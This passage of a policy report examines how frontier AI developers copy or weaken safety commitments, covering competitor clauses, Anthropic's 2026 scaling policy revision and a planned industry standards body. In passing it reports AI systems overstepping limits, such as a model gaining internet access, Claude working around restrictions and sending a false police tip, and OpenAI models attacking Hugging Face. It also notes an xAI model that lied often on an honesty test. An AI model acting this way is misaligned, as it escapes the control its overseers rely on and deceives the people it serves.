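Small changes in these grades don't mean much. OpenAI's latest score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and the panel had a new member. xAI's fall is more serious, since reviewers criticised its weak tests and Grok's reported mass production of sexual images of children. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the survey.

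#### Do ratings change conduct?

If ratings influenced companies directly, companies should first make the easy changes that improve their grades. Publishing a whistleblowing policy may be one example. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index with a full public policy, which it had released after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. The index had recommended this, but so had other groups, and Anthropic could also have been following OpenAI.

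Several companies have ignored much of the Future of Life Institute's advice. DeepSeek still has no published framework after three editions of the institute's ratings, and Z.ai has none after four. The leading companies may also have improved their documents for other reasons. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

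Ratings may have more influence through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study's author interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. AI ratings already serve a similar purpose. CSIS cites low scores from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI to argue that binding law should replace voluntary frameworks.

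The index graded Mistral for the first time in July 2026, which allows a small test of whether grades affect adoption. Moonshot AI has no framework and isn't in the index. If Mistral publishes a framework within a year and Moonshot doesn't, that would be some evidence that Mistral's bad grade had an effect, although pressure from the EU would explain the difference equally well.

### Cutting off the internet in autumn 2026

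Incidents can also make competitors adopt the same practice within weeks. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed them on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

On 9 October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

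If these restrictions count as one practice, the first-follower lag was 19 days from OpenAI's pause, or eight from the day it resumed training. That is among the shortest lags for any safety practice, but it is weak evidence of imitation. Each company had its own incident, and Anthropic's false tip came about two months before OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's restriction also applies to frontier training, while Anthropic's applies to evaluations. Cutting off internet access is an obvious response to a model that misuses it, so a company could easily choose it without a rival's example.

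OpenAI's troubles may still have prompted Anthropic to look for the same problem, even if Anthropic then found the solution by itself. The attack on Hugging Face was public by August, which gave every other developer a good reason to search its own records for similar behaviour. California's investigation of OpenAI gave competitors a legal reason as well.

Imitation would be a better explanation if a developer with no such incident also cut off access. It is also too early to tell whether the restrictions will last, because Anthropic called its measure a suspension, and AI agents that will work on the internet need realistic tests at some point.

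### Protections for minors

Chatbot companies also introduced protections for children at around the same time as one another. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed safeguards over time. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT 34 days after the lawsuit.

Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October, two months after Reuters revealed that its internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In November Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats, a year after a bereaved mother sued the company.

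Imitation may have affected the design of these features, but each company was mainly responding to its own scandal. The three companies also faced the same authorities. In September the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from them about how their chatbots affect children, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots.

The protections spread quickly partly because the victims' families could sue and name the product they blamed. Lawsuits put much less pressure on developers to adopt biological safeguards, because nobody can sue over an attack that hasn't happened.

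## How weaker commitments spread

Companies can copy each other's exceptions as well as safeguards. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival's comparable model has weaker ones. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework (METR's twelve companies plus Shanghai AI Lab), and at least six of the frameworks contained some version of this clause. The count comes from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025).

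### Competitor clauses

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the danger that already exists. Developers have good reason to measure this, because a chatbot that only repeats information about pathogens found in any library book adds little risk, however alarming its answers look. They usually compare the model with what people could do without AI, or with older models. A competitor clause instead compares it with a rival's current model, which is odd by the standards of other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

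Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a global catastrophe was imminent because a clearly bad actor was developing AI recklessly, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only after consulting governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. It might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a small amount of risk. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

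Google DeepMind followed on 4 February 2025, 112 days after Anthropic. In the second version of its framework, it said that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI added a more detailed clause on 15 April, 182 days after Anthropic. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition would still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above those of its weakest competitor.

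Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published vaguer provisions in February 2025. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, for example, a model that gives no more help than a rival's might not count as a catastrophic risk.

Competitor clauses therefore spread about as quickly as the frameworks themselves, which reached the first rival in 90 days and the second in 241. But the later companies may not have got the idea from Anthropic. METR's original post introducing scaling policies, quoted in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), had already advised developers to allow themselves this flexibility in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. OpenAI's 2023 framework linked to a METR post on such policies, so OpenAI could have found the suggestion there.

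Google DeepMind deleted its sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it relax the security of a model's weights if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security.

### Three judgements a company must make

A company has to establish three things before it uses a competitor clause: that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would barely raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to do this.

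Developers struggle to measure even their own models' abilities. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, and it knows far less about competitors' models. Competitors may use different tests or exaggerate their published results, and a company that overestimates a rival's model has an excuse to relax its own safety commitments.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. Developers keep some secret, and outsiders cannot see others, such as the removal of dangerous material from training data. Two companies may also get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably judge each other's safeguards when they lack rigorous methods for judging their own.

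Open-weight models are an exception, because outsiders can test them directly, as they did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. So a developer could more easily justify using a competitor clause against Z.ai than against a closed rival like Google.

Even a company that is right about its rival may be wrong about the total risk. When a terrorist can already get help from one unguarded model, a second adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. For example, someone who can't run a large open-weight model may already have an account with a popular chatbot.

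Harm from accidents adds up across companies because it depends on how many people use each product. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that harms one in every 100,000 users. With 10 million users, it would harm 100 people. If a company with 100 million users copied the rival's rules and had the same rate of accidents, it would harm another 1,000. The risk of losing control of an AI system can add up too. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping their developer's control, there is almost a 2 per cent chance that at least one will.

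All of these judgements are also open to bias, because the company saves money if it decides it can relax its safeguards. Legal risk might discourage this, since a company that introduces a safeguard and later removes it would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### How small steps add up

An industry's safeguards can weaken a lot even if every company follows its own rules. Suppose five developers together create 100 units of risk a year, and each may loosen its safeguards if doing so raises the industry's total risk by no more than 5 per cent.

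Alder goes first, and the total risk rises to 105. Birch measures its change against the new total, so it can raise the total to 110.25. After all five companies have made a change, the total is about 128. If each company does this once a year, the total reaches 265 after four years, yet every company can truthfully say that none of its changes added more than 5 per cent.

The developers could prevent this by measuring every change against the original 100 units and counting each other's changes. The total could then never exceed 105. But someone would have to track the total risk from frontier AI, and no regulator or other body does. Williams and colleagues compare the gradual increase in risk to slowly heating a frog in water. Standards could also collapse suddenly if one developer dropped its safeguards and all the others used that developer as their baseline.

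*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar drift led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals in its booster rockets for years, but every safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Engineers who wanted to delay the last launch had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that each AI model released without a disaster lowers the standard for the next in the same way. They chose three famous disasters as case studies, so their evidence shows how such drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

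### Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped its general pause commitment, a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The old policy's competitor clause had let Anthropic lower this high standard if rivals were less careful. The new policy sets a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to exceed only in certain circumstances.

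The table compares the two versions.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A general promise, with a competitor clause | A promise for two specific situations |
| Current protections against biological and chemical misuse | Required | Still required |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required for more capable future models | Only a recommendation to the whole industry |
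| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of progress in one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Separate category |
| Officer responsible for the policy, and anonymous reporting by staff | Yes | Yes |
| Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap | No | Yes |

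Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two situations in which the company would still pause. Both involve only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. A separate matching clause covers individual safeguards but requires no delay.

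The most dangerous case falls between these two, when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to stop in that case.

#### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the weaker promises. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In a Risk Report, unlike in a system card, Anthropic has to estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify continuing. If it thinks a model poses a significant risk, it must say so, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

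Anthropic can still cite its rivals' behaviour as a reason to go ahead. If it does, its report must compare their safeguards with its own and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, must approve the report. In effect, this keeps the old competitor clause but requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

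Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from Anthropic's own staff and models. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable. They are not binding, but the company has promised to grade its progress in public.

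Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times since February. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, still contains the Risk Reports, the roadmap and the commitments about competitors.

### The case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The invented company Hazel is in this situation, and it loses heavily by making a pause commitment that no rival shares.

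Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic and had earlier helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies, thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were achievable. It got teams across the company to cooperate on making Claude resist jailbreaks, which he believes they wouldn't otherwise have managed. But the next level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protections ready without a pause that might last for years.

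He also felt great pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not reached the next threshold, because crossing it would have been so burdensome. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A company may lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous, a situation Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". Nine months after Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Karnofsky expects that pausing at such a moment would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

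Karnofsky rejects the charge that the revision starts a race to the bottom. He doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long on its own, so he thinks companies lose little by admitting it. In his view, abandoning the promise at the last minute would have set a worse example. He hopes rivals will publish their own Risk Reports and roadmaps, and that outsiders will compare them and shame the weaker ones.

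His account also suggests that the pause commitment had some influence at Anthropic. If everyone there had expected the company to ignore it, crossing a threshold would have seemed less serious. The disagreement is about whether that influence improved safety or mainly distorted the company's judgement.

### GovAI and the critics

GovAI's assessment was mixed. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote it and had also worked on the brief about competitor clauses, disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. Anthropic had dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. Williams and Freund preferred this to pausing and falling behind, or to keeping the promise and then using the competitor clause to escape it.

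They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts much more attention than one that publishes a report admitting to high risk. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They argued that if the real obstacle is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

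Some critics see a broken promise. A commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter had long considered protection from state-backed hackers unachievable and had told employees so, but they dismissed the objection. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else does it first.

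Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher criticizes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore remain voluntary. This is a serious weakness because the strongest part of the law is its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

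GovAI and the critics agree that the old promise was conditional as written, but they disagree about how much it mattered that so many people believed it.

### What rivals did next

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewer's judgement therefore calls for some care, but the changes are visible in the published frameworks.

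OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened some of their commitments before Anthropic's revision. The OpenAI framework that the institute examined dates from April 2025, 315 days before that revision, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused OpenAI to weaken its commitments. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework on 17 April 2026, 52 days after Anthropic's, but had made some of its commitments depend on competitors more than a year earlier. The institute doesn't say which version voided Google DeepMind's pause commitments.

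Meta is the most plausible case of a company following Anthropic. It published its second framework on 7 April 2026, 42 days after Anthropic's revision, and the institute found that Meta had also weakened its commitment on pausing. But a company as large as Meta may well have begun a major rewrite before February, when Anthropic published its revision.

By June 2026 the leading companies said they would pause only together, and none offered to go first. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements were conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify.

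Rivals have been slower to adopt the new documents than Karnofsky hoped. In March 2026 GovAI wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Meta's second framework comes closest, since it makes one of the company's directors responsible for "preparedness reports" and for separate reports on internal use. Google DeepMind published separate risk assessments of individual models in 2025, before Anthropic's first Risk Report. No rival is known to have published a comparable roadmap.

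If more companies publish such reports, the law may be the reason. GovAI notes that Risk Reports contain much the same information as the catastrophic risk reports that California's law and the EU's code require.

### Counting the changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared old and new frameworks line by line for the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firm it was.

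Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share is the same excluding relocations. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so a framework could grow longer while many of its older commitments became weaker.

Developers often did not clearly disclose these changes. In the eight pairs where the developer had published some account of its revision, the accounts did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes. They omitted 30 per cent entirely, and for the rest they mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the particular commitment. They did not clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

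AI did most of the coding. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and other runs and models repeated all or part of the work. Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 results and later re-examined 249 on which the runs disagreed, but no other person coded them independently. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies in the study. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since 56 of the 60 changes to Anthropic's existing commitments in 2026 were coded as weakening, removal or relocation. When two other Claude models coded a sample, the percentages changed by a few points but the main findings held.

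The table arranges Zhu's counts by date, leaving out two minor revisions by xAI and the revisions by Microsoft and Naver.

| Revision | Date | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
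| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

In this table, 77 per cent of the changes to rivals' existing commitments before February 2026 weakened them (64 of 83), compared with 55 per cent afterwards (41 of 74). The share should have risen if Anthropic's 2026 revision had set off a general retreat. Meta and Google DeepMind both strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

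These totals are a crude guide, because a promise to pause counts the same as a promise to update a document. Meta could strengthen thirteen minor commitments, weaken the one that mattered most and still look more careful overall. The totals also don't show whether a company follows its written promises. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model for programmers.

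### Did one retreat cause another?

There is good evidence that several leading developers weakened their safety commitments between 2024 and 2026, but much less evidence that any of them did so because another developer had. No rival is known to have cited Anthropic's revision as a reason for revising its own commitments, whereas Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up closed models.

Shared pressures could explain most of the pattern. All four companies were competing for the same customers, and none could count on a law to restrain the others. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Two companies with that view might drop similar promises without influencing each other.

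Competitor clauses are stronger evidence that firms respond to each other, because they explicitly allow a company to change its safeguards based on a rival's conduct. But they describe what a company might do, and Anthropic replaced its clause without ever using it.

OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, under way in August 2026, is a better test of Anthropic's influence than the revisions so far. OpenAI had not changed the framework since before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, so outsiders can compare the versions from before and after that decision. But Astra's hacking ability also prompted the rewrite, so only an explicit reference to Anthropic's reasoning would confirm that influence.

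## Ways to make rivals follow good practices

A safety framework can also commit a developer to matching the practices of its most careful rival rather than its least careful one. Other proposals would make good practices easier to copy, more profitable to adopt, or compulsory.

### Matching clauses

In February 2026, Anthropic committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and can match them at comparable cost. The same policy dropped Anthropic's general pause commitment. GovAI called the matching commitment a valuable addition and encouraged other companies to make similar ones.

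Strong evidence is easiest to get for safeguards that outsiders can measure. If a tester runs the same thousand jailbreak attempts against two companies' chatbots, and 50 succeed against the first and 200 against the second, the second company would find it hard to deny that its rival is better protected. Outsiders can't run a similar test on the security of model weights, so a developer could fall far behind its rivals there without triggering the clause. The cost condition is also loose, since a classifier may be cheap for the company that designed it and expensive for one that has to build its own. Even when the clause applies, it only requires the company to make an effort, not to delay a release.

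Even so, a clause like this could make it less risky for a rival to go first. Suppose a strict new safeguard would earn two invented companies, Hazel and Linden, $20 million a year each if both adopted it, but would lose Hazel $60 million if Linden didn't follow. If Hazel thinks Linden is 50 per cent likely to follow, it expects to lose $20 million (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 60). If a matching clause from Linden raises Hazel's estimate to 90 per cent, Hazel expects to gain $12 million. This works only if Hazel trusts the clause. If Linden would earn more by not adopting the safeguard, as in a prisoner's dilemma, it would have good reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

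If every developer had a matching clause and honoured it, the best existing safeguard of each kind would eventually become standard. Judging by the scores from Stelling and colleagues, that would more than double the median framework's score for safeguards. Improving on those safeguards would require inventing new ones, which a matching clause doesn't oblige anyone to do.

A developer's policy can also have both a matching clause and a competitor clause. If Hazel has such a policy, and Alder has better safeguards than Hazel while Birch has worse ones, Hazel would have to try to catch up with Alder but might also be allowed to lower its own safeguards towards Birch's. To raise standards reliably, Hazel's policy would have to give the matching clause priority.

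### Tests, templates and code

Developers can make a practice cheaper for rivals by releasing it in a ready-to-use form. Hazel expected to gain $6 million a year by publishing system cards, which cost it $5 million to prepare. A free template and a ready-made set of tests might cut that cost to $2 million. Hazel would then still come out $2 million ahead if its legal risk disappeared and reporters lost interest, instead of losing $1 million.

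Giving rivals free material does much less to spread practices whose main drawback is delay. Even if Hazel could write and administer a pause commitment for free, the commitment would still cost it $50 million a year. The Model Context Protocol and the testing tool Petri both reached Anthropic's rivals ready to use, but neither required a company to hold back a product.

Some safety material is also too dangerous to publish. A full set of test questions about pathogens could help an attacker, and developers might train their models on the answers, deliberately or not. Cybersecurity companies have a similar problem, so they publish general advice but often share the details of new attacks only in closed groups. AI developers could likewise publish the method behind a biological test and give the questions only to vetted testers.

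If all nine companies in the AI Safety Index relied on the same test and it missed a danger, no company would have a different test that might catch it.

### Buyers, insurers and recruits

A large buyer can demand safety practices in its contracts, including practices that mainly protect people other than the buyer. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year in profit from public agencies, and the agencies begin to require independent safety tests that cost the developer $15 million a year. The developer would run the tests, because losing the contracts would cost it more. Governments are the most promising buyers, since they have reason to care about harm to the public as well as to themselves. But procurement rules have no effect on a developer that doesn't want the contract, and they work poorly if every agency asks for a different report.

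Insurers could reward safety with lower premiums. If Hazel has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $2 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 million a year to cover it. A safeguard that halved the chance could save Hazel $10 million a year. However, insurers need records of past accidents to estimate such chances, and there are few useful records for rare AI disasters. Insurers also limit how much they pay. If an accident did $200 billion of damage and Hazel's policy covered only $2 billion, the premium would reflect a hundredth of the harm. Insurance is therefore better suited to common, moderate losses, such as an AI agent leaking a customer's files.

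Buyers and insurers need test results they can compare. They learn little from comparing the score of a model that had one attempt at each hacking exercise with that of a rival that had twelve. A common format would fix that, although developers might then concentrate on whatever it measured.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts more weight on recruits than on customers. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He adds that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

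Practices could plausibly spread this way between companies that compete for the same researchers, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, and he doesn't name the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters.

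### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum compared its members' safety frameworks and found that each covers at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking, and AI systems that act against people's intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Besides capability thresholds, it identifies thresholds for deciding whether safeguards make a model with a dangerous ability safe enough to release or train further.

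The comparison gives members a common vocabulary, but each sets its own thresholds. Developers also have forums where they can privately disclose risks to each other. For example, a company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn its rivals before attackers learn of it. These warnings are voluntary and take little effort.

The Forum has not settled the problem behind competitor clauses. It acknowledges that measuring risk against current models can lead to "risk creep" and that a fixed baseline may put careful developers at a disadvantage. It suggests that common practices might help, but doesn't say which baseline to use.

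Its reach is also limited. When it published the comparison, all six members already had a framework, and the four companies in the AI Safety Index that lack one were not members.

### A standards body without a regulator

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a stronger organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the public proposal to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for a standards body led by the United States. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it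 by early 2027, without government oversight.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, the plan had four main parts. The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should also test models itself, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does.

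The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. But FINRA gets much of its power from the government. American law requires most brokers to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A developer could decline to join a voluntary AI body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the planned body would have. Without any, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which were backed by a regulator.

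The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

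### What competition law allows

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, particularly agreements to limit what they sell. One developer can warn another about a new jailbreak without customers losing anything, but if the two agree not to release any new models before June, customers have to wait, and a court might object even if the companies' only motive was safety. A standards body could also face legal trouble if its founders used it to keep competitors out.

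OpenAI and Anthropic have described the legal limits on coordination differently. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Both could be right, because sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

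Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, for a narrow exemption from competition law. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. As described, the exemption would protect Hazel's warning to Linden but not an agreement to delay releases. By mid-September, lawmakers had reportedly added the proposal to the annual defence bill, but any AI measure looked unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

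### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his proposal to slow AI development. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that similarly misaligned but more capable models could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Under the proposal, companies could keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

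The proposal has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

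Embedded evaluators could make the later steps easier by exposing broken promises sooner. In the example of Hazel and Linden, Linden does better by keeping its promise only if it values next year's money at least 60 per cent as much as this year's. That threshold would fall to 36 per cent if evaluators discovered cheating after six months instead of a year. The evaluators would need to be free to report what they found, and they could do nothing about a company that kept them out.

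OpenAI responded within four days of Amodei's essay. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same and didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. This was only a promise, while Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

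Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also welcomed Amodei's proposal. President Trump, however, dismissed fears about AI's existential risks as "a hoax". Two weeks later Trump hosted the signing of a White House accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed it and made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators.

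The hardest part of Amodei's plan is a shared limit on pace. He expects countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

### Who writes the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing development. A company in the lead has less to lose if everyone slows down. However, Anthropic has also called for a government agency that could block the company's releases.

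Smaller firms also worry that the largest developers will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A standard that costs $20 million a year to meet would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. 李 reports concern that the planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

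One answer is to apply the strictest rules only to models above a certain level of capability, and to let smaller developers and independent experts help set that level. But a capable model from a small company can do as much harm as one from a large company. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the body's first round of assessments. If their models reached the threshold, exempting them to protect competition would leave capable models outside the strictest safety rules.

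Common standards could also entrench poor practices. GovAI warns the industry not to settle on one approach too early, because current frameworks won't be adequate for more capable models. This is a good reason not to standardise tests for loss of control, where the science is young. The concern matters less for internal audits and risk committees, which other industries have used for decades. To reduce this risk, a standard can also set only minimum requirements and include a review date.

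Meta rejects an important part of the idea. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. The table summarises the developers' positions on checks before release.

| Developer | Who would check new models | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency | Yes, if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with randomly assigned assessors |
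| OpenAI | CAISI, with a larger role | Not addressed | Yes, under every state's law |
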